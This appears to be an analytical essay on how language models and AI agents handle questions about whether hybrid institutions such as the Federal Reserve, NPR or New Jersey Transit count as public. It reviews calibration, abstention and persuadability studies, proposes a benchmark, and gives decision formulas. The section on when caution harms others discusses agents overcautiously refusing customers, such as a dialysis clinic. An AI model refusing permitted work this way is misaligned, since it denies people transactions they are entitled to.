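To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. The models' average confidence was higher for the 20-year range than for the 1-year range, but the difference was too small. It rose from 34.2 percent to 80.5 percent, while the true probability rose from 9.6 percent to 92.0 percent.

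This pattern, which psychologists also find in people, would be awkward for hybrid institutions, because they are the cases where users most need a warning. But the models in the study are now old, and the five that reason at length before answering did much better on the life-expectancy questions, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. The researchers discarded 54 answers in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. Such answers might be the best ones in a test about disputed status.

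Newer models can be underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 distinguished true claims from false ones better than chance, but they were so underconfident that answering 50 percent every time would have earned a better Brier score. A developer therefore has to base any correction for status questions on the model's results on such questions, because subtracting a standard amount from its confidence could make an underconfident model worse.

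The closest legal evidence comes from *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 European human rights cases, half of which ended in a finding of a violation. The models had Brier scores of 0.197 and 0.207 and expected calibration errors of 0.158 and 0.205, respectively. Given one case with a violation and one without, each model would assign a higher probability of violation to the case that had one about 84 percent of the time, roughly as often as a simple program that counts words. The models thus ranked cases better than they estimated probabilities.

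Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also found that using standard formulas for weighing evidence to combine the models' scores for each paragraph made the probabilities much worse, raising the ECE to about 0.46. The formulas assumed that 90 percent of cases end in a violation, as in the training data, but only half did in the test. Adjusting a model on a list of mostly state-owned firms and then applying it to ordinary companies risks the same error.

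### Declining to answer

Abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer, is useful only if a model does it on the right questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with passages from American judicial opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose the description that states what that case decided from several options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

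The six generative models still chose a wrong description on 38 to 86 percent of the altered questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing best and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, doing worst. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong description 30 percent of the time, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the questions that did have a right answer. Each generative model abstained on fewer than 8 percent of those questions.

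In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When no description was correct, the model still chose one 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Making the model abstain whenever its confidence was below 90 percent removed many of the errors, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find such a cutoff.

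These are mostly small, inexpensive models, and Demir ran the generative ones with little reasoning, so their error rates don't show how the strongest systems would perform. Hybrid institutions create a similar task. Suppose a user asks whether a Reserve Bank must release its records, and a search returns the tort, tax and bribery rulings. A model should recognize that none of them answers the question, instead of choosing the one that sounds most relevant.

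Disagreement between two models is an easy way to flag answers for human review, even if their agreement proves little. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of all questions, while unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, and in legal work it is usually far more harmful.

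Another approach is to tell a model how much errors matter. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule with a threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60 percent sure should abstain.

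Models do not follow this rule well. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the rule and a set of short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were reacting to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold. Even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

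Larger models respond somewhat to the threshold. According to Moon's summary of Kalai and colleagues' own test, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answered would have.

Moon also tried having a separate program decide whether to answer, by comparing an estimate of the model's chance of being right with the threshold. This guarantees the system answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly beat having the model decide. But when Moon tuned the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the system scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by never answering. A cutoff tuned on American companies may likewise fail on foreign central banks.

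A model that calls an institution's status disputed is making a definite claim, such as "Two appeals courts disagree and the Supreme Court has not ruled," which can be true or false. If a test counts that claim as an abstention, it gives no credit to a model that knows about the split, and it treats a model that calls every status unsettled as cautious, even though that model is often wrong.

### Predicting how experts will divide

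If the target is the label distribution, a model has to predict how people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* with 60 combinations of model size, prompt and reasoning style. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

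Much of the study compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base and trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the human split in only 18 percent of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Prompting a chat model to reason step by step before answering improved its match in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself probably did not cause the reasoning models' poorer results. In a sample of outputs the researchers read, the reasoning models usually treated the instructions as if everyone would apply them in the same way, whereas the chat models described how people with different backgrounds might respond.

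On the divisive items, asking a model directly what share of people would choose an answer worked better in 98 percent of comparisons than asking it the question ten times and counting the replies. Asking repeatedly was better for finding the majority's answer.

Ni and colleagues point out that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities. If people split 60 to 40 and a model is 100 percent confident in the majority's answer, its calibration error is zero, but it has missed the disagreement. Their result therefore does not conflict with Michael and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better calibrated.

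Ni and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the uncertainty of somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated only weakly with people's disagreement about emotions, at 0.20 to 0.24. An older, much smaller model trained on people's labels reached 0.47. But the study measured uncertainty by repeated sampling, the weaker method in Ni and colleagues' comparison, so it may have underestimated what the models could report if asked.

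Neither study used legal questions. People disagree about whether a comment is annoyed or amused because they read tone differently, whereas lawyers cite tests and precedents that a model can look up. Models might therefore predict lawyers' disagreements better, but a reasoning model might do worse if it treats a legal test as having one correct application.

### A benchmark for institutional status

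No published benchmark appears to test whether models can determine an institution's legal status under a stated rule. *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER* (2026) labels organizations named in US congressional bills as agencies, committees and other types, with "association" as a catch-all. None of its labels refers to a legal rule. *GPBam* (2026) tests whether models can write full legal opinions for German public-law exams.

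Every question in a benchmark for institutional status should specify the institution, the rule, the jurisdiction and the date. Otherwise, two correct answers could contradict each other. The benchmark also needs several kinds of question, because no single score covers settled, incomplete and disputed cases.

| Kind of question | Example | What the model gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Is the San Francisco Reserve Bank a federal agency under the Tort Claims Act, in a California federal court, on June 1, 2026? | Yes or no, with confidence | Accuracy, Brier score, ECE |
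| Settled pair | Is the same Bank a federal instrumentality for state taxes, in the same court on the same date? | Yes or no, with confidence | Credit only if both answers in the pair are right |
| Missing fact | Is the invented grid company a foreign instrumentality by share ownership, if the state's percentage is withheld? | The fact it needs | Rates of wrong answers and of needless abstention |
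| Disputed among experts | Is the grid company an instrumentality under US bribery law, if political appointees hold half the senior posts? | The share of lawyers who would say yes | Squared distance from a panel's votes |
| Awaiting a ruling | Will the D.C. Circuit hold that the Institute of Peace exercises executive power, as forecast on December 5, 2026? | Probabilities for yes, no and no decision on the point | Brier score after the case ends |

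The settled questions are controls for detecting a model that calls everything disputed. The paired questions detect a model that carries a label from one rule to another. Each question with a missing fact should have a second version that includes the fact, so that a model cannot score well by always abstaining. The possible rulings should include "no decision on the point" because courts often decide a case without classifying the institution.

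Forecasting questions should not reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that many studies give models text written after the decision, which can reveal the result. Accounts of the facts taken from a judgment, like those in Saka's test, carry this risk. The benchmark should supply only documents filed before the forecast date, as Lera and colleagues did. It should also use rulings issued after each model's training data ended, a precaution that *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) takes with forecasts of cancer trials. If an agent has web access, its search tool should exclude material published after the forecast date. *Galette* can still serve as a settled question, but it can no longer test forecasting in a model that has read about it.

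For the disputed questions, a panel of 15 lawyers would give a standard error of about 13 points when opinion is evenly divided. That is precise enough to tell a split panel from a nearly unanimous one, but not to rank models that differ by a few points on a single question. The panel should include lawyers who usually act for governments and lawyers who usually sue them, and each should answer independently and give reasons. The published benchmark should include each vote, because a different mix of lawyers would produce a different target. Developers who only want to adjust a model's probabilities could ask one lawyer per institution and cover many institutions, since Tao and colleagues found that one unaggregated label per item worked as well for that purpose as the full distribution.

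The design's main weakness is that court rulings on status are rare. With 50 rulings and 70 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and several rulings about one company add less precision than the same number about different companies. The forecasting results would take years to become precise. Meanwhile, the benchmark should report each kind of question separately, state what share of the institutions are public, and put all questions about one institution in either the tuning set or the test set. It should also withhold some questions, as *GPBam* does with its exam cases, so that developers cannot train on them.

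Every question names its rule, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant can work out which rule matters. The assistant has to do this before any of these measures applies, because a person who asks whether the Federal Reserve is private usually doesn't name a rule.

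## How a model should answer questions about status

A model asked "Is the BBC public?" can pick one meaning of "public" and answer without mentioning the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what a contested term means.

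Choosing one reading of a term collapses an ambiguity only if no reading is clearly correct. The paper covers both words with several separate meanings and words with one meaning but unclear boundaries. "Public" has both problems. It can mean that a state owns the institution, that citizens can request its records, or that it serves everyone. Someone who settles on ownership still has to decide how large a share is enough to make the institution public.

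Courts also reduce several meanings to one whenever they decide a case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models differ from courts and other human interpreters in three ways. First, people ask the same few models a huge range of questions, so one model's tendency affects many answers. Second, users may treat a polished reply as final, whereas they would treat a friend's answer as one opinion. Third, a court follows a known procedure and gives reasons that the losing side can appeal, while a chat reply usually offers neither.

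Some of the nine possible harms the paper lists closely fit questions about status. The user may never learn that another reading existed, or that the institution was a borderline case. The model may also replace the user's criterion with its own and present the result as neutral. For example, a model that calls the invented grid company private because the state holds only 48 percent gives ownership more weight than the state's veto. If an analyst copies that answer into a dataset, it can become the default for everyone who later uses the data.

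Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and that doing so is a problem only when it causes one of these harms. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often models do this or how often it harms users.

### Twitter's labels for NPR and the BBC

Twitter's media labels show the harm a one-word answer can do, although people chose them, not a model. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, labeled NPR's main account "US state-affiliated media". NPR is a private American nonprofit that produces radio news. Twitter already applied such labels to RT, which the Russian government controls, and to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

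Twitter's policy defined state-affiliated media as outlets whose editorial content a government controls, whether through money, political pressure or control over production. Until that week, the policy had named NPR and the BBC as examples of outlets that receive state money but fall outside the definition because they are editorially independent. NPR said that less than 1 percent of its annual budget came directly from the federal government. The indirect share was larger, because local stations received federal grants and paid NPR for programs.

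Within days Twitter changed the label to "government-funded media" and gave it to the BBC's main account too. The BBC objected that the British public funds it through the license fee. The new label was more accurate than the old one, because households must by law pay the fee to watch live television and the government sets its level. But many readers had just seen the two labels used almost interchangeably, and could take "government-funded" to mean "government-controlled". NPR stopped posting on Twitter. Twitter changed the BBC's label to "publicly funded media", and before the end of the month it dropped all such labels, including the accurate warnings on RT and Xinhua.

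The label "state-affiliated" caused trouble because it combined funding with editorial control. RT has both government funding and government editorial control, whereas NPR had a little government funding and no government editorial control. No single word would have worked for the BBC either. Britain's statistics office places it in central government for the national accounts, and the country's Freedom of Information Act covers it, except for material it holds for journalism, art or literature. A model asked "Is the BBC state media?" should therefore say who pays for the BBC and who decides what it broadcasts. It should also date the answer. In July 2025 Congress canceled the federal money for public broadcasting, so "government-funded" would soon have been out of date for NPR.

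### Answers that change with the wording

The meaning a model picks can depend on how the user phrases the question. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models can show how ordinary people use words because they train on so much text. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning in *Prompting from the bench*.

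The researchers gave GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device damaged in a car is a car "accessory". Each dispute came in nine versions, for 1,242 questions per model. One version asked for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered or whether the model agreed with a statement, or offered the same two options in a different order. The researchers treated the probability that a model gave to "yes" or "no" as its judgment, and compared the results with answers from 1,338 American adults.

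Slight changes in a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' judgments correlated at best moderately with people's, and some models showed a correlation only for certain versions of the question. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could choose the phrasing that produces the answer it wants.

The models in the study are now old, and it measured one-word answers, not replies the models had reasoned through. Current models may be steadier. Ordinary meaning is also the wrong target for many questions about status, because a survey of the public would not show what "instrumentality" means in bribery law. The method is still useful, though. A developer can ask a model whether a company is a public body under a given rule, and separately whether it is *not* one. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent the first time and 50 percent the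 second, the two add up to 120 percent instead of 100, and the extra 20 points come from the wording of the questions.

### Answers that change with the advocate

A user may also argue for an answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured how much the quality of an argument affects a model's decision. It treated a dissent as the sign of a hard legal question and used 15 split appeals court decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and together wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side.

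Twenty "judges" then decided the cases. Some were different models, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning. Each judge received the facts and one argument from each side, always by two different advocates, and named a winner. The experiment had 24,000 trials in all. Since the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would choose each advocate about half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that even split:

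|*m*₁ – *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, out of *n*. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, the score is 0.25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63 and about 90 percent of the time. The rate was highest when DeepSeek's chat model was the judge, and about 67 percent when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro with the larger of its two reasoning budgets. In half the trials, the advocates had also seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This changed most judges' scores only a little, which suggests that how an argument was presented mattered as well as its content.

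A low score can reflect poor judgment. A judge that tossed a coin would score zero, and GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest scores in the experiment when run with minimal reasoning. The researchers found signs that some models seemed firm only because they could not tell a strong argument from a weak one. Since a judge should be open to good arguments, a high score is not always a fault. The study also cannot show how often the models were wrong, because experts disagreed about all 15 cases.

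A model that classifies an institution rarely sees equally good arguments for both sides. A transit company has lawyers to argue its case, while a person hit by one of its buses may have only a blog post. A user who spends three paragraphs arguing that the Federal Reserve is a private cartel presents only one side. Before answering, a model should look for the best argument on the other side, or construct one if it finds none. It should also check whether it prefers a page for its reasoning or its style.

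### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The Model Spec, whose current version dates from October 29, 2026, is OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This applies when someone asks about an institution's status without reference to a particular rule.

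The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), says that the facts in a reply to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it, and that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older text is still a fair guide. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did Congress let a private company print our money?" contains at least one such premise. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, under the October version, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but it can take a side if they ask it to.

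Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. An earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one, a model should hedge only where it has real doubt.

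According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new version, a model should cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request where it can and ask for clarification where it needs to. OpenAI warns there against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A new subsection explains how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to infer what the user intends. For questions about status, this context should help the model choose which rule to apply, but it should not affect the result under that rule. For example, a model can reasonably start with tax law if the user has mentioned being a tax accountant, but a user's stated distrust of the Federal Reserve is no reason to call it private.

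The February 2025 version told models to answer legal questions with information but not regulated advice, and to keep any disclaimer short. A model can follow this by explaining what the courts have held about New Jersey Transit without telling an injured passenger whether to sue.

One example in the October 2025 version concerns the jirga, an institution outside the ordinary court system. A user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The approved reply describes a council of elders that resolves disputes under customary law. It notes that jirgas are trusted, but that critics say some of their rulings conflict with national law. OpenAI rejects a reply saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. The approved reply is better because it explains how the institution works and lets the user judge it.

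This guidance is general and does not tell a model how to find the rule that matters. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so its rules are evidence of how the company wants models to behave, which may differ from what a user gets.

### The parts of a good answer

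A good answer about a hybrid institution has five parts: the rule, the best-supported status under that rule, the strongest contrary view, the date of the law, and the fact that would change the answer. They can fit into a few sentences. Suppose someone in New York asks whether New Jersey Transit is part of the state of New Jersey, because one of its buses hit them. A model could reply:

> The company doesn't count as part of New Jersey for a lawsuit in a New York court. In 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that it does not share the state's immunity there. The governor's power to veto anything the company's board does supports New Jersey's side, but the Court gave it little weight. The answer might change if New Jersey passed a law making the state pay the company's debts.

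A model should describe the rule in words the user would recognize, such as "a lawsuit in a New York court", and add the legal citation only for users who want it. Naming the rule also protects the user if the model has guessed the wrong one. Someone who wanted to know about employee pensions can see at once that the reply answers a different question.

If a binding authority gives the institution's status, that is the best-supported status. Otherwise, the best-supported status is the one that the legal test most probably produces on the known facts. The model should say which of these it is reporting, because "the Court held" and "a court would probably hold" call for different degrees of trust. In the second case, giving a probability is useful if the developer has checked the model's calibration on similar questions.

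The strongest contrary view is the argument a good lawyer for the other side would make first. It should be specific enough for the user to judge, as the governor's veto is, so "some experts disagree" is too vague.

A model should give the date of the law or ruling it relies on, rather than the date its own training ended. A user who reads "As of my last update" learns when training ended, but not whether the ruling is from 1982 or last June. For the United States Institute of Peace, the model should give the date of the order in force and mention that an appeal is pending.

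To find the fact that would change the answer, a model can look for the criterion that the institution most narrowly meets or fails. The grid company is just over 2 percentage points short of the majority state ownership that the American immunity statute requires, so the model should mention the state's shareholding. The fact to mention is the missing record if the status is unknown, and often the next ruling if it is disputed.

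### Two replies about the Federal Reserve

Suppose a user asks, "Is the Federal Reserve part of the government?" and gives no reason for asking. Here is a poor reply:

> No. The Federal Reserve is a private corporation owned by banks. However, its status is complex and much debated, and many people consider it part of the government. You may want to consult a legal professional.

Here is a better one:

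> Yes, although part of it has private shareholders. The Board of Governors, which leads the system, is a federal agency. The President appoints its seven members, who have seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. The best argument for "no" is that the twelve regional Reserve Banks are corporations whose stock belongs to commercial banks. But the banks cannot sell that stock, it does not give them ordinary shareholder control, and Congress can change the whole system by law. This is true as of December 2026. If you are asking because of a lawsuit, a tax or a records request, it would help to know which, because the answer may differ between the Board and the Reserve Banks.

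The poor reply applies a description of the Reserve Banks to the whole system. The better reply names both bodies, so the user can see which one each fact is about.

"Owned by banks" also suggests that commercial banks set interest rates, which is false even though the ownership claim is roughly true of the Reserve Banks. The better reply corrects this by stating how many votes the Governors have. Someone who asks whether the Federal Reserve is part of the government often wants to know who is in charge, so a model can reasonably assume that purpose when the question doesn't mention a specific rule.

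Both replies acknowledge another view. The poor one says "many people consider it part of the government", which presents a legal fact about the Board as a popular opinion and gives the user no way to weigh the two sides. The better reply states the opposing argument, then explains why it is not enough.

The poor reply has no date. The Supreme Court changed the law on independent agencies in June 2026 and kept an exception for the Federal Reserve. The basic answer stayed the same, but someone who reads the reply next year cannot tell whether it reflects the change.

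Finally, the poor reply refers the user to a lawyer, which is excessive for what may be a trivia question. The better reply lists the situations in which the details matter and offers to continue.

A developer can use the same example to test how sensitive a model is to wording. If the user asks "Is the Federal Reserve private?", the first word of the answer should change from "yes" to "no", and the rest should stay nearly the same. If the user instead asks why the government lets a private company run the money supply, the model should correct the premise and then give the same facts.

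### When to ask which rule the user means

A model should answer at once if every plausible rule leads to the same status. A finance ministry, for example, is public under all of them, so the user doesn't need to explain why they are asking. The model should also answer at once when the context makes one rule much more likely than the others, as the accident did for New Jersey Transit, or when the user is only curious and a general description will do.

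A clarifying question is worthwhile when the plausible rules give different results and the user is about to rely on one of them. If a compliance officer asks, "Is this power company state-owned? I need it for a form," the form might concern bribery, subsidies or statistics. Asking what the form is for is quicker than explaining all three rules. If only two rules are plausible, the model can give both results in two sentences and save the user a turn.

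The choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the probability that the model's best guess about the rule is right, *L* the loss if it answers under the wrong rule, and *c* the cost of asking. The model should ask when

(1 – *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user half a minute to answer. If the model guesses instead and gets it wrong, a student loses about a minute rephrasing the question. Even with a 30 percent chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, so the model should answer without asking. A lawyer who files in the wrong court because of a wrong guess might lose ten hours. Even with a 10 percent chance of a wrong guess, the expected loss is an hour, so the model should ask.

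Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but rough estimates are usually enough because the losses differ so much. Naming the rule in an answer also helps, because a lawyer who reads "for a suit in federal court" will notice a wrong assumption before acting on it. This reduces *L* and makes a clarifying question less necessary.

A model should ask clarifying questions that the user can answer, such as "Are you trying to sue the institution, get documents from it or pay it?" "Which legal test do you have in mind?" is a poor question for most people, because they don't know that there are several.

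### Hedging and false balance

One objection is that such answers hedge too much. People ask a short question because they want a short answer. If every reply comes with conditions, users learn to skip them, including the ones that matter. A model that qualifies everything is also hard to prove wrong. Some evidence supports the objection. Most of the models that Zheng, Lee and colleagues tested on Supreme Court opinions tended to choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" where a law-trained reader gave a definite answer.

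The objection is right about sentences such as "this is a complex topic", which make a reply less definite without adding information. A condition such as "private for accident claims, federal for state taxes" makes a reply more definite, because it contains two claims and either could turn out to be false. A model should delete a qualification if the user wouldn't do anything different after reading it. For a finance ministry, that leaves only "yes". For the Federal Reserve, it may leave only the first sentence of the better reply, which is enough for a voice assistant.

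Even useful conditions take time to read, and a user in a hurry may prefer a much shorter answer that is slightly worse. The model should therefore put the status first and the rest in order of importance, so that a reader who stops early still gets the main point. If a user insists on one word, the model can give the best one and name the rule it assumed.

Another objection is that including a contrary view puts weak views on the same level as strong ones. A reader who sees one sentence for each side may conclude that experts are evenly divided. The belief that the Federal Reserve is a secret private company would then take up half of every answer about it.

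A good answer includes the strongest contrary view rather than the most popular one, and indicates how strong it is. Justice Thomas's argument that the Federal Reserve's Governors should have no special protection from dismissal is serious, and a model can present it as a dissenting argument that lost in June 2026. The claim that the whole Federal Reserve is a private company is false of the Board. A model should correct this claim if the user raises it, but otherwise has no reason to mention it. OpenAI likewise told its models in 2025 to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective.

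Somebody still has to decide which views are serious, and a losing argument can become law, as the argument against *Humphrey's Executor* did. A reasonable test is whether a judge or a responsible authority has adopted the view, or whether it follows from facts and legal texts that the other side accepts. This test favors people who already hold office, and it will sometimes leave out a good new argument. It also gives the model's developer some of the power that Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about, since choosing which views to mention influences how users understand the institution. If the model names the court or author behind each view, users can at least look up the argument and judge its strength.

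## How an AI agent should act when a rule depends on status

An assistant answering a question can tell the user that a company is probably private but that a court might disagree, and leave the decision to the user. An agent arranging a dinner with the company has to follow either the rule for public bodies or the rule for private ones, even if it is unsure which applies, unless it finds an action that both rules allow or passes the decision to a person.

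An agent that is unsure of an institution's status should compare how much harm each possible error would do. Choosing the more probable status is often a mistake. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, because a wasted premium costs far less than an uninsured fire.

### The threshold for treating a body as public

Let *p* be the probability that an institution is public under the rule in question. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly treating a private body as public, and *M* the cost of wrongly treating a public body as private. An agent that treats the institution as public makes an error only if it is private, so the expected cost is (1 – *p*) × *F*. An agent that treats it as private makes an error only if it is public, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Treating it as public is cheaper when

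(1 – *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the agent should treat the body as public when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and the agent should act on the more probable status. If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10 percent.

Suppose a sales manager at an American engineering company asks its hospitality agent to invite an engineer from a partly state-owned foreign power company to dinner and a football match. The American company's policy allows foreign officials nothing more than a working lunch. Under American bribery law, the engineer is an official if the power company is an instrumentality of the state, which depends on the control and function factors in *Esquenazi*. Offering only lunch to someone who is not an official costs the company about $200 in lost goodwill.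 Taking an official to the match costs $50,000 on average, because most such evenings cause no trouble but a few lead to very expensive investigations. Lunch therefore has the lower expected cost if the probability that the engineer is an official is above 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4 percent.

If the agent puts the probability that the power company is an instrumentality at 10 percent, it should still treat the company as public and offer lunch. Treating the company as private has an expected cost of $5,000, compared with $180 for treating it as public.

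With a threshold this low, the agent doesn't need a precise probability, which helps because models' stated confidence is often unreliable. It would offer lunch whether it estimated the probability at 3 percent or 30 percent. Even if the company has overestimated *M* tenfold, the threshold rises only to 3.8 percent.

Precise probability estimates matter for firms that look plainly private. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invitations to such firms, gives each a 1 percent chance of being an instrumentality, and offers lunch every time. This costs about $200,000 in goodwill but should prevent $500,000 in losses. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the same lunches prevent only $50,000 in losses. Few models have been tested on whether they can tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, so the company should estimate the rate from its own past reviews.

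*M* should include both the penalty and the harm bribery does to the public whom the official is supposed to serve, even when enforcement is slow. If *M* included only the penalty, the formula would let the agent break the law when the penalty was small. For example, if the penalty for entertaining an official were only $100, the threshold would be 67 percent, and the agent would take guests to football matches even when they were more likely than not to be officials. The formula is also only for cases where the agent doubts whether a rule applies. If the agent knows the engineer is an official, it should follow the policy, whatever the penalty.

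### Actions that satisfy both classifications

Before an agent compares the consequences of classifying an institution one way or the other, it should look for an action that complies with the rules for both classifications. Suppose a bus injures a passenger. If the bus company is a public body, the passenger must send it a notice of the claim within 90 days. If it is private, the passenger has two years to sue. An agent working for the passenger's lawyer can send the notice within 90 days without classifying the company. It should also check whether the public-body rule makes claimants wait for a reply before they sue, because the reply has to arrive before the two years run out.

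The working lunch is another such action, since a company doesn't have to take an engineer to a football match even if the engineer's firm is private. Similarly, a journalist's agent can cite the Freedom of Information Act in a records request and add that the journalist would still be grateful for the documents if the Act doesn't apply.

When the rules for each possible status require opposite things, no action satisfies both. Suppose a hospital must publish the bids it receives if it is a public body, but must honor its promise to keep them confidential if it is private. Publication can't be undone, so the agent should keep the bids confidential for now and get the hospital's status settled before the publication deadline.

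An agent that follows the rule for public bodies as a precaution should not state that the body is public. For example, answering "yes" to a bank form's question about state ownership as a precaution could be a false statement. In a database, the agent should write something like "treated as public under the gifts policy", with the date and the reason. Otherwise another agent may later mistake the precaution for a finding that the body is public.

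### When caution harms someone else

The $200 in the hospitality example counts only the company's own loss. Many cautious actions also impose costs on other people. Suppose a medical supplier needs a license to sell to bodies that a certain foreign state controls. A clinic in that country, with a minority state shareholder, orders filters for its dialysis machines. If the supplier's agent refuses the order, the supplier loses $200 in profit, and the clinic, if it is private and entitled to buy, loses $20,000 finding filters elsewhere at short notice.

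If *M* is again $50,000 and the agent ignores the clinic's loss, the threshold is 0.4 percent and the agent will refuse almost every customer with a state shareholder. If it counts the loss, *F* is $20,200 and the threshold is about 29 percent. The agent would therefore refuse a clinic with a 10 percent chance of being state-controlled under the first calculation but not under the second. A company that sets its agent's costs should include losses to customers, although it has a financial reason to leave them out.

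These refusals would fall mostly on customers from countries where the state holds shares in many firms. One supplier's refusal may do little harm, but if many suppliers use the same model with the same settings, the clinic may find nobody willing to sell. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement, so perfect compliance by machines may be possible but undesirable. Its example is a self-driving car that refuses to break the speed limit in a medical emergency.

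An agent that refuses a customer should name the rule it applied and the document that would change the result, such as a share register. The customer can then correct an error that the supplier would have no reason to look for.

### Decisions that belong to a human

An agent can also ask a person to decide. If the person will get the answer right, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the cheaper of the agent's own two options:

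cost of asking < the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 – *p*) × *F*

In the hospitality example, the right-hand side is $180, and it can't exceed $199 at any probability because the agent can always choose lunch instead. Paying a lawyer $300 to classify the power company would therefore be a waste. For the clinic, at a 10 percent probability, the right-hand side is $5,000, so a lawyer's opinion is worth buying. Referral is most useful when both errors are expensive.

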